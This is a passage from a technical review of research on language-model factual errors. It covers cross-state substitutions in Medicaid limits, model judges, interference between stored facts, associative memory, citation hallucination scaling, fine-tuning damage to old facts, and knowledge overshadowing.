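The loosest rule gives three to five times as many substitutions as the strictest, because it counts some of the asked state's own numbers as another state's. In a typical case, Claude answered 16% for Indiana's parent standard. That equals the Texas standard with the disregard added, but it was also Indiana's own standard in 2022. Even expanding the check from three past editions to the full set removed 6 of Claude's 16 substitutions and 7 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 32. Feng did not check the data books from before 2018, which use a different layout, so a few of the remaining substitutions may be the asked state's own values from those years.

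The strictest rule also excludes numbers that the data book lists for the state in the question under another heading, such as a different group of people. This may exclude too many answers. If a model retrieved Kentucky's limit when asked about Indiana, and the same number happened to appear elsewhere in Indiana's rows, the rule would discard a genuine substitution. Some of the 8 and 15 answers that remain could still be coincidences. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than these figures, but the loosest count is clearly much too high.

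Feng also looked for evidence of one possible cause of the substitutions, that facts a model knows well displace facts it knows badly. If so, when a model gives a state's limit correctly, that limit should turn up as a wrong answer for other states more often than a limit the model gets wrong. Feng calls this "known-fact leakage". The test used only the 35 source states whose value no other state shared, since nobody can trace a shared value to one state.

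Neither model showed a significant effect (p = 0.41 and 0.66). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, so differences like these would often arise by chance. But a test with 35 source states would probably miss a moderate effect, and Feng says the result does not show that the mechanism is absent. The test therefore does not support the displacement hypothesis, but it is only weak evidence against it.

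The study covers one policy area, two models and one wording. It gives good evidence that these models often repeat a value belonging to another state, but the percentages may not hold for other kinds of fact.

### Reference lists, chance and repeats

Feng's results suggest that counting substitutions requires a complete list of the values each subject has had. Without one, a subject's own old or differently defined values will be mistaken for another subject's. The list would have to include former headquarters and registered offices for companies, and the other cities in each person's life for birthplaces. If a model says Obama was born in Chicago, for example, the error probably comes from his having lived there, not from one of the many people who were born there.

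Researchers must still choose the order in which they check the list. Feng checks the state in the question first, which keeps the count of cross-state errors low but may inflate the count of out-of-date answers, since some of those may have come from another state. Feng also reports the counts under several rules, so readers can see how much they depend on this order.

Some wrong answers will also match another state by coincidence. Each of Feng's quantities takes 30 to 36 different values across the country, and a match counts with or without the disregard, so about 66 numbers could qualify as another state's value. Suppose all of them lay between 140% and 339%, and a model that knew nothing picked a whole number in that range at random. There are 200 numbers to choose from, so about a third of its answers would match some state. In general, the expected number of chance matches is

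$$E = \sum_i \sum_{v \in M_i} q_i(v)$$

where $M_i$ is the set of wrong values that would count as a match on question $i$, and $q_i(v)$ is the probability that a model would give the value $v$ without having retrieved it from another state.

Estimating $q_i$ is hard because models do not guess evenly. A model trained on many Medicaid limits will probably guess a number of the usual size, where real limits are crowded together, and so match more than a third of the time. Feng warns that a match alone is weak evidence for this reason, but does not estimate how many matches chance would produce. GPT-5.6 Sol made 40 reproducible errors that neither the asked state's records nor a federal figure explained. Of these, 25 matched another state and 15 matched nothing. The match rate is well above a third, but it is hard to say how far it exceeds a realistic baseline.

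A rough test for chance matches would be to move every wrong answer up or down by a point or two and count the matches again. The shifted numbers would be about the same size as the originals, but no model gave them. If they matched other states' limits nearly as often, most of the original matches would probably be coincidences. The test would fail if real limits favoured certain endings, such as 0 and 5.

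Repeated tests are necessary because a model may give a different wrong answer each time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the five best models solved 96 to 98% of elementary tasks on one attempt, but passed all four prompts in a related family only 85.8% of the time on average. Most of the failures involved images, so the exact figures do not apply to factual recall.

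A single run can still give a good estimate of an overall rate. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, so lucky and unlucky guesses largely average out. But one run cannot show whether a particular wrong answer is stable enough to be worth tracing. Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues did in the study described earlier, is a stronger check than repeating it verbatim, because at temperature 0 a model will usually produce the same guess again when the wording is the same.

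### Model judges

Feng could check numbers against a table, but most facts are not numbers. For names and longer answers, someone has to decide whether the answer is wrong and in what way. Researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to do this.

Automatic measures of similarity are a poor substitute for a judge. When *ReFACT* scored corrections by how close they were in meaning to the right answer, plausible corrections that reversed the scientific facts still scored above 0.85. Marín described the same difficulty with "Sydney" and "Canberra". Similarity scores cannot find errors, but they can help to sort them once a judge has identified them.

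*ReFACT* tests whether models can find small errors in otherwise correct text. The researchers started from highly rated answers on r/AskScience, a strictly moderated forum where people with scientific training answer questions. A language model then introduced one kind of error into each answer, either reversing a statement or replacing a term. In one answer about cells replicating, "your DNA" became "your RNA". A second program filtered out replacements that were synonyms. Human annotators kept only the altered answers that were coherent, relevant and false. In one batch of 400, they kept a little under 60%. The final set has 1,001 question-answer pairs, and the 474 with a replaced term closely resemble wrong-entity near misses.

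The researchers first showed nine models one answer at a time and asked whether it contained an error. They scored the replies by accuracy and by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that contain an error with the share of answers containing an error that the model flags. A perfect F1 is 1. GPT-4o scored 0.67 on both measures. When the researchers showed it the original and altered answers side by side and asked it to find the altered one, its F1 fell to 0.53.

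This is surprising because a comparison should help. Accuracy fell less, from 0.67 to 0.60 for GPT-4o, though guessing would give about 0.50. F1 fell for eight of the nine models, but accuracy fell for only six and rose for the other three. The results are stronger evidence that these judges were weak than that comparison makes judges worse.

Finding the exact error was even harder, and it matters more for counting near misses because the type of error depends on which detail is wrong. GPT-4o located the replaced term 47% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B only 13%. When the smaller and larger open models chose the wrong place, about 61% of their choices were unrelated to the real error. They often picked a prominent scientific term instead. Even when the researchers marked the wrong term, GPT-4o restored the original only 28% of the time, though the scoring required the exact wording and may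 have rejected some acceptable answers. Giving the models examples or asking them to reason step by step did not generally improve their judgments. Gemma-3-27B's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.64 with both.

*ReFACT* concludes that its results cast doubt on the common practice of using models to grade factual answers. That conclusion is reasonable for judges that rely on their own knowledge, but it applies less well to short-answer tests. The judges in *ReFACT* had no reference answer, so they had to know the science. A judge given the reference answer "Honolulu" only has to recognize that "Chicago" is a different city. The strongest judge in the study was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models know far more, so the scores are a poor guide to how well they would do the same task.

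A judge with a reference answer can mark "Chicago" wrong, but to classify the error it also needs the fact that Obama lived there. This again requires a list of related facts. Researchers could supply that list with the correct answer, so that the judge matches texts instead of recalling facts. For items with a fixed structure, such as references, they can compare each field separately. In either case, people would need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, because a judge that recalls facts in the same way as the model it grades may accept the same near misses.

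## Interference and blending between stored facts

Feng's results show that many wrong answers are true of something else, but matching a wrong answer to a fact in a table does not explain how that fact reached the answer. One explanation is that a model retrieves several stored facts at once and outputs the strongest. Researchers usually call this interference between facts or features, and "blending" is an informal description of the same idea.

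### How stored facts could mix

Because a model's stored facts share dimensions, reading out one fact picks up a little of the others. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from four families of open models in which the squared overlap between two vectors is about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap would be about 0.016. But if $K$ unrelated facts are active at full strength, their combined contribution is typically about $\sqrt{K/d}$, or about 0.3 for 400 facts in the same 4,096 dimensions.

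Interference produces a similar-but-wrong answer only when the interfering fact is related to the question. An unrelated fact would produce an unrelated error, such as a chemical element in place of a birthplace. There are two reasons to expect interference from related facts. First, if Obama's vector holds all his attributes, it already contains Chicago when the model retrieves his birthplace, and an imprecise readout will partly pick up Chicago too. Second, similar subjects tend to have similar vectors, so a readout that responds to one will partly respond to the other.

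*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that similar vectors are associated with confusion in a pretrained model. On a two-choice test covering about 7,800 entities, Llama-2 7B tended to be more accurate on entities whose vectors were well separated from the others. This is only a correlation, and well-separated entities may differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in text.

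Finally, the model has to output something, and greedy decoding picks the strongest component even if its lead is tiny.

A mixed internal state does not usually produce a mixed answer. If the final vector gives Honolulu and Chicago almost equal scores, the model still prints one name or the other, because the vocabulary has no token for a city halfway between them. If it prints "Chicago", the answer is a substitution, and a reader cannot tell that Honolulu scored almost as high.

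A composite can arise when an answer has several tokens or fields, because the model reads out each one separately and may draw on a different fact each time. The false reference to "MuSR" described earlier had the right title but the wrong venue and one wrong author. Single names are less prone to this because the earlier tokens limit what can follow. Few continuations of "Chi" other than "cago", for example, make the name of a city. A paper's title limits its year much less. In numbers, the earlier digits may or may not limit the later ones. If a model writes a ZIP code digit by digit, the codes for Ronkonkoma (11779) and Port Jefferson (11777) share their first four digits, so the model can confuse them only at the last.

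An answer can contain several wrong details without being a blend of stored facts, because later details can follow from an earlier mistake. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, and the models almost never gave the right answer when asked separately. Much of what followed the first error therefore depended on that particular error, whether or not stored facts had mixed.

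### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, Obama's vector contains Honolulu, his birthplace, at strength 1.0 and Chicago, where he worked, at strength 1.2. When the model is asked for his birthplace, the selector should pass Honolulu and block Chicago, but it lets through half of Chicago's strength, or 0.6.

Let $h$ and $k$ be arrows of length 1 for Honolulu and Chicago, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The readout is $v = 1.0h + 0.6k$. Each city's logit is the extent to which $v$ points along that city's arrow:

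$$z_{\text{Honolulu}} = 1.0 + 0.6c, \qquad z_{\text{Chicago}} = 0.6 + 1.0c$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the selection margin, the lead of the correct answer over its strongest rival:

$$\text{margin} = (1 - c)(1.0 - 0.6)$$

The margin is 0.40 if the two arrows are at right angles ($c = 0$), but only 0.16 if they are similar, with $c = 0.6$. Honolulu has the higher score in both cases.

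We can treat the small contributions from everything else the model has stored as noise added to the margin. If this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the model answers "Chicago" about 2% of the time when $c = 0$ and about 21% of the time when $c = 0.6$, so the same leak causes roughly nine times as many errors when the cities have similar vectors.

In this example, overlap shrinks the margin but cannot reverse it, so it causes errors only when there is noise. Leakage can reverse the margin if the selector lets through more than five-sixths of the wrong relation. Chicago's strength would then exceed 1.0, and the model would usually answer "Chicago" however different the two vectors were. A higher starting strength for Chicago would have the same effect, and a fact might gain such strength by appearing often in the training text.

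The error rates depend on where the noise enters. The calculation adds it to the final margin, and the error rate rises from 2% to 21% as overlap increases. If the noise instead affected the readout vector equally in every direction, similar cities would receive similar noise, some of it would cancel, and the error rate would rise only to about 10%.

### Errors in a small trained model

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by training models that were too small for their task. If a subject's vector has fewer dimensions than their theory requires, the subject's attributes have to share them, and a readout should return a mixture. The theory predicts that the model will often answer with a different attribute of the same subject, and sometimes with an attribute of a similar subject or one whose vector is close to that of the correct answer.

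Researchers trained one-layer transformers on 65,536 random facts, covering 4,096 subjects with 16 relations each. Models with 128 dimensions learned all the facts, while models with 48 dimensions, or three per relation, got 59% right. The researchers then sorted every error, counting a subject or attribute as "nearby" if it was among the ten closest.

| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Same subject, wrong relation | Nearby subject | Nearby attribute | Median rank of correct answer |
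|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random guessing | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

In the models with 24 to 48 dimensions, 84 to 89% of the errors were of a predicted kind. Nearly all of these gave the right subject's answer to the wrong question, as if a model answered "Chicago" when asked for Obama's birthplace. With 48 dimensions, the correct answer received 36% of the probability and the subject's 15 other attributes together received 34%. The paper describes the correct answer as "typically the runner-up" when this model was wrong, but its median rank was third out of 4,096.

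A model might split its probability among several answers without having mixed the facts, because it had learned a subject's 16 attributes but not which relation each belonged to. The frozen model provides better evidence of mixing. Its subject vectors stayed at their random starting values, so it had to store the facts elsewhere in the network. It was about as accurate as the 48-dimensional model, but only 39% of its errors were wrong-relation errors, compared with 84% for the 48-dimensional model. A simple shortage of capacity would not explain that difference, so how a model stores its facts affects which mistakes it makes.

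The results fit some near misses better than others. In Feng's Medicaid tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often gave the right kind of limit for the wrong state. The equivalent error in the small model, an answer from a nearby subject, made up only about 3% of errors, although that is more than ten times the chance rate. However, the small model's subjects had random facts, whereas real states have similar names, rules and often numbers, so their vectors may be much more crowded.

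Another difference is that all 16 relations drew on the same pool of answers, so no answer was obviously unsuitable for a question. Chughtai and colleagues found that some components in a real model raise the logits of every answer of the right type. A model asked for Obama's birthplace should therefore rule out "lawyer" much more easily than "Chicago". If leakage of this kind occurs in real models, it should mostly cause errors between relations with the same type of answer, such as where someone was born and where they lived.

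Ravfogel and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on five pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They trained a simple linear readout to predict each attribute of a subject from the vector at the subject's last token. The readout worked best on people and worst on films. On a separate set of facts drawn from Wikipedia, it ranked the correct token first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The attributes are therefore present in a form that a later layer could select from, as the theory requires. But the researchers did not examine the models' mistakes in these tests, and they leave open whether real models make errors in the same way.

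### Associative memory and false memories

Physicists and neural network researchers studied interference between memories long before language models existed. An associative memory is a system that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or damaged copy. The best-known example is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. It has $D$ units, each set to +1 or −1, and stores $K$ patterns of the same length. Every state $\sigma$ of the network has an energy, which is low when the state resembles a stored pattern $\xi^{\mu}$:

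$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{D}\xi_i^{\mu}\sigma_i\Big)^2$$

The network changes one unit at a time, and only when the change lowers the energy. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a ball rolling downhill. The valley where the ball stops, called a minimum, represents the recalled memory.

Storing too many patterns destroys the valleys. Suppose a network of $D$ units stores $K$ random patterns and starts exactly at one of them. That pattern pushes each unit towards its correct value with a strength of about $D$, while the other patterns push it in random directions with a combined strength of about $\sqrt{KD}$. The ratio of signal to noise is about $\sqrt{D/K}$. With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, the ratio is 3.2 and each unit has about a 0.08% chance of changing to the wrong value. With 1,000 patterns, the ratio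 is 1 and the chance is 16%, so the network soon drifts away from the memory.

It may then settle in a spurious minimum, a stable state that matches no stored pattern. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* that false memories can also appear in a network that still recalls every stored pattern perfectly. In their network, each pattern influences only the states within a certain distance of it. Where the regions around two or more patterns overlap, a new minimum can form at the average of those patterns. In one test, the network stored compressed versions of 40 images and could still retrieve all of them, but it also acquired extra memories that looked like plausible, often blurry, new images.

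Hoover and colleagues call these extra states "emergent memories" and compare them to hallucinations. In both cases, stored items interfere and produce something that looks right but was never stored. The comparison helps explain how a model can give the wrong city in one context and the right city in another, because a false memory need not replace a true one.

An emergent memory is an average, so it is more like a composite than a substitution. "Chicago" is a real item that the model has stored, not a point between Chicago and another city. A language model's internal state could be a blend of the two, but choosing a token would turn it back into a real name. Krotov and colleagues describe image-generating models that they trained on points from a circle. With two points, the model memorised them. With nine, it began to produce spurious points, and with 1,000 it had learned the whole circle.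 Averaging is useful for learning a circle because it fills the gaps between the training points, but there is nothing to fill in between two people's birthplaces.

A more basic difference is that a Hopfield network keeps updating until it settles, whereas a transformer produces a token after a fixed number of layers. Krotov and colleagues stress this contrast. The two architectures are mathematically linked, because one modern associative memory updates its state with the same softmax-weighted average that attention uses. But attention averages over the tokens in the prompt, and the facts in question are in the model's weights.

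Some researchers nevertheless look for similar valleys in language models. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) reports that pushing the vectors of factual answers towards certain regions makes a false answer more likely. It treats this as direct evidence of a basin, the area from which a system rolls into a particular valley. That conclusion seems too strong, because moving a vector towards a region where errors are common could cause errors even if nothing was pulling it there.

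*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) applies the idea to successive tokens, which do give a system time to settle. It compares correct and false continuations of the same prompt, which start from the same internal state and separate when the model samples its first token. Disturbing a correct continuation at a single step made it go wrong in 87.5% of cases. This is consistent with an early choice being one that can be hard to undo, but it does not show that the choice came from a mixture of stored facts.

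### Model size, rare topics and false references

A signal-to-noise argument like the one for Hopfield networks also predicts which facts a language model should get wrong. Smith and colleagues assume that a fact's signal grows with how often it appears in training. The noise falls as the model gets larger, because vectors with more dimensions overlap less. A model should recall a fact when

$$s(f) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

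where $s(f)$ is the signal of a fact with frequency $f$, and $N$ is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. Small models should therefore lose rare facts first.

To test this, the researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. This comparison distinguishes near misses, such as a real paper with the wrong year, from complete inventions.

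Each field received a verdict $v$, from 1 for a match to −1 for a contradiction. A field that the service could not confirm scored 0, and a missing field did not count at all. The score for authenticity is a weighted average, with negative totals set to zero:

$$\text{authenticity} = \max\left(0, \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

The weights $w$ are 0.25 each for the title and identifier, 0.20 for the authors, and 0.15 each for the year and venue. For example, a reference with no identifier and a wrong year, but everything else correct, scores 0.45 out of 0.75, or 0.60. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic and called the result quality.

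For 16 models whose size is public, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a quality of about 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.57 on one with a million. Making the model ten times larger would raise the quality on the smaller topic to about 0.70, so model size has a much stronger effect than the amount of literature.

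The curve explains about 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2 = 0.60$). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Consistent with this, the larger model could recall less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model.

These results show when recall fails more clearly than how it fails. Any account in which large models learn more, and learn common facts better, would predict a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the data are consistent with their curve but do not rule out others. Their argument also treats the overlapping vectors as nearly random, so on its own it does not explain why the intruding fact would be related to the question. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) makes a similar objection to explanations based on limited capacity.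 A model that runs out of room might simply forget, so limited capacity does not explain why it gives a confident false answer instead.

The verdicts on individual references are more informative about near misses. The study gives the shares of fully verified and unverified references for Llama models of three sizes, and the remaining columns can be calculated from those shares.

| Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified | In between, as a share of all flawed references |
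|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| 70B | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| 405B | 72% | 15% | 13% | 54% |

Larger models produced fewer of both kinds of flawed reference, but the number of unverified references fell faster, so the group in between grew from 40% to 54% of all flawed references. If most of that group were real papers with corrupted details, near misses would make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

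It is hard to tell how much of the group fits that description, because the group includes both references that the service marked as real but containing an error and references that it passed to a human. When people checked a sample, all 61 references in the first category were real papers, but 52 of the 66 in the second were not. The service also overlooked some near misses. In the same sample, it failed to confirm 17 references to real papers, all of which had a wrong detail such as the year or a co-author.

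Even a confirmed near miss may come from guessing rather than blending. A model may recall a title but guess the year because it never learned the date. The smallest models seemed to rely on such guesses. Of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" in its references on all 24 topics.

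The study also covers only one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. It uses the size of a topic's literature as a stand-in for the topic's frequency in training data, but that size also reflects how many different facts there are to learn. The researchers did not vary the training data, so they cannot show that frequency causes the difference. Their error margins treat all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent, which makes the fit look more certain than it is.

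The lead author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors carried out the human check and excluded his ratings. SourceVerify's ratings matched the human ratings 94.4% of the time, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real. The team has published the verified references for the open models, so others can repeat most of the analysis.

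### New facts that damage old ones

The best experimental evidence that overlap matters in pretrained models comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why this can make a model forget facts. They fine-tuned their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, and tested it on other facts it had known reliably. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on the old ones fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

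Training a model on new facts might damage what it already knows because the model runs out of capacity, because training on unfamiliar answers teaches it to guess, or because the new facts interfere with stored ones. To test for interference, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Limited capacity or learned guessing should do similar damage with either kind of name, while interference should do more damage when the new names resemble real ones.

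The researchers also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for the invented names were to its vectors for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each set.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
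|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage increased with similarity at every step. The model lost 39 points after learning a million new facts with realistic names, but no more than 4 after learning a million with random identifiers, although it learned both sets completely. This difference is hard to explain as a general lack of capacity.

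Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, and each possible answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. Learning that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a$ changes the logit of $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two names' vectors. If enough such changes accumulate, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". As in the worked example, an old fact is safer when its margin is large compared with the interference.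 The theory predicts the order of the four sets of names but not the size of the losses.

These results make the role of overlap much more plausible, because the researchers varied it directly. But they concern damage done while a model learns new facts, and the blending explanation is mainly about retrieving facts the model has already stored. Pretraining also mixes old and new facts and repeats many of them, which gives a model more chances to repair the damage. The accuracy losses include all wrong answers, whether or not they came from a similar fact.

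The researchers also tested ways to prevent the damage. In self-distillation, they first trained the model briefly on familiar questions and saved a copy. They then taught it the new facts while penalising it whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. Self-distillation also reduced the movement of the internal vectors for old subjects, to about the level seen when the new names were random identifiers.

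If the model does not need new facts, a simpler option is to train only its attention layers and freeze the rest. A model trained this way kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, but learned only about 1% of the new ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training, but only 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

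### Models without attention

If near misses come from facts sharing dimensions, they should also occur in models that do not use attention. Some researchers instead blame attention, because it retrieves whatever is associated with the prompt, whether or not it applies. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which instead carry information forward in a running summary of the text. Both families learned from the same data with the same tokens, so the researchers could match them by size.

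The largest models with and without attention, at 2.8 billion parameters each, were tested on 200 questions from SimpleQA. Each answered only 3 correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. Removing attention did not improve recall, but the test could hardly have shown a difference because both models had learned so few of the answers. The researchers accept that attention may still play a smaller role.

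On an easier set of 111 facts, such as national capitals, and with no supporting text, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model answered 103 correctly and the Pythia model 95. Mamba's score shows that a model can recall common facts without attention. The two model families also differ in other ways, so the gap between their scores may have nothing to do with attention.

Attention made a clearer difference when the prompt contained a false statement about one of these facts. The larger Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and the Mamba model in 566. Those errors came from the prompt, so they provide little evidence of how stored facts interfere. A fairer test of blending would use questions that both kinds of model get right about half the time and check whether their wrong answers belong to the same subject or to a similar one.

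## Common facts displacing rarer ones

Overshadowing is the hypothesis that a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording or subject. If it is right, questions about the rare fact should often receive the common answer, and the reverse should seldom happen. Interference can also explain why a model confuses two facts, but it doesn't predict which way the error will go. If the vectors for Obama's birthplace and workplace overlap, a model could answer "Honolulu" when asked where he worked as easily as "Chicago" when asked where he was born.

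In the earlier worked example, Chicago would start out stronger than Honolulu because training text links it to Obama more often. Frequency may also have an effect later, since *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that it helps determine which token the final readout favours by default.

Feng tested for a similar effect, known-fact leakage among Medicaid limits, and found nothing significant. But the test compared limits that a model knew with limits it did not know, so it tested the effect of frequency only indirectly.

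### The law of overshadowing

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) gave an early account of how common facts displace rarer ones, and several of the same researchers then tried to measure the effect. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models on controlled sets of statements that never contradicted each other, so false training text could not explain the errors.

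Each statement has some shared words, some distinctive words and an answer. In one example, five statements ask where an event took place, describe five different events, and give the answer "Dubai". A sixth asks the same question about another event and gives "Istanbul". Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Dubai" for the sixth event too. The researchers measured it with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

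If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai prompts and 45% of the Istanbul prompts, $R$ is 0.5. Dividing by the rate on the Dubai prompts adjusts for models that have not fully learned the common answer.

For the main experiment, the researchers built statements from random tokens, so that no model could know anything about them beforehand, and trained each model from scratch. They varied one quantity at a time:

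- **Relative popularity** ($P$) is the number of common statements for each rare one, from 2 to 100.
- **Relative length** ($L$) is the length of the shared and distinctive words together, divided by the length of the distinctive words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", which one model completed with "Kim Jong Un", they count seven tokens. Only "singer" is distinctive, so $L$ is 7.
- **Model size** ($S$) ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

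In each case, $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

$$R(P) = \alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta\log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters and the quantities with a subscript $c$ are fitted constants. Going from 5 common statements per rare one to 10 adds as much to $R$ as going from 50 to 100. This increase cannot continue indefinitely, because a model is unlikely to give the common answer more often to rare prompts than to common ones.

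Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as overgeneralisation. As a model compresses what it learns, the short distinctive part stops having a separate effect, and the model responds as if it had seen only the shared words. They suggest that larger models compress more and so lose more of these distinctions. They also derive an upper bound on the model's error for common statements. One term, $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2m}$, shrinks as the number of common statements $m$ grows, where $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. Another term shrinks as $L$ grows. However, the bound does not address model size, and a tighter bound on errors for common statements does not prove that the model makes more errors on rare ones.

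The best evidence for the law is that the lines fitted to the random-token models also predicted $R$ for existing models that the researchers fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%.

"Popularity" has an unusual meaning in these experiments: how often an answer follows a certain kind of question. Each event appears equally often, so the Istanbul statement is no rarer than any single Dubai statement, but "Dubai" is the more common answer. The results therefore show that a model learns a default answer for a familiar pattern and applies it to exceptions. This could well explain why a model gives a big city as the birthplace of an obscure person. The results are less direct evidence about cases where two facts concern the same person and one appears far more often than the other.

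The tests on pretrained models are much smaller. The researchers gave OLMo, an open model with a public training corpus, a handful of requests that combined two conditions. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The condition it ignored was usually the one that appeared less often in the corpus. DeepSeek-V3 credited a less famous paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title to Kaplan, who co-wrote a famous paper on scaling laws. This is a clear case of a common fact replacing a rarer one, as predicted, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often this happens.

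### Subtracting the common answer

If a model is ignoring a word in the question, removing that word should barely change its answer. Zhang and colleagues' decoding method, CoDA, uses this to find neglected words and then strengthen their effect, without further training. It masks one word at a time and compares the probabilities of the next token with and without it. Once it finds a neglected word, it scores each plausible token $y$ by

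$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

where $X$ is the full question and $X'$ is the question without the word. A token counts as plausible if its probability is at least 1% of the top token's.

Suppose a model asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning gives "Bengio" a probability of 0.50 and a correct name 0.10. Without "African", the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01. The scores are then about −0.18 for "Bengio" and 2.30 for the correct name, so the correct name wins. (These numbers are invented, though a Qwen model did give Bengio as its answer.)

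The researchers report gains of 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 percentage points on three sets of tests. Each figure is the best single result from two models and several tasks. The table gives results for Llama-2 7B.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a proverb with an unusual ending that the prompt specifies | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Answering from a passage whose key name the researchers changed | 8.5% | 26.8% |
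| Dating events, from the overshadowing set | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.7% | 41.2% |

The large gains come from tests designed so that a familiar pattern competes with something specific in the prompt. In the first two tests, the prompt contains the information the model needs. Accuracy on ordinary factual questions barely improved, so either overshadowing causes few of the errors on those questions or this method does not correct it.

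### Are wrong answers more popular than the truth?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested the hypothesis more broadly by asking six models ordinary questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

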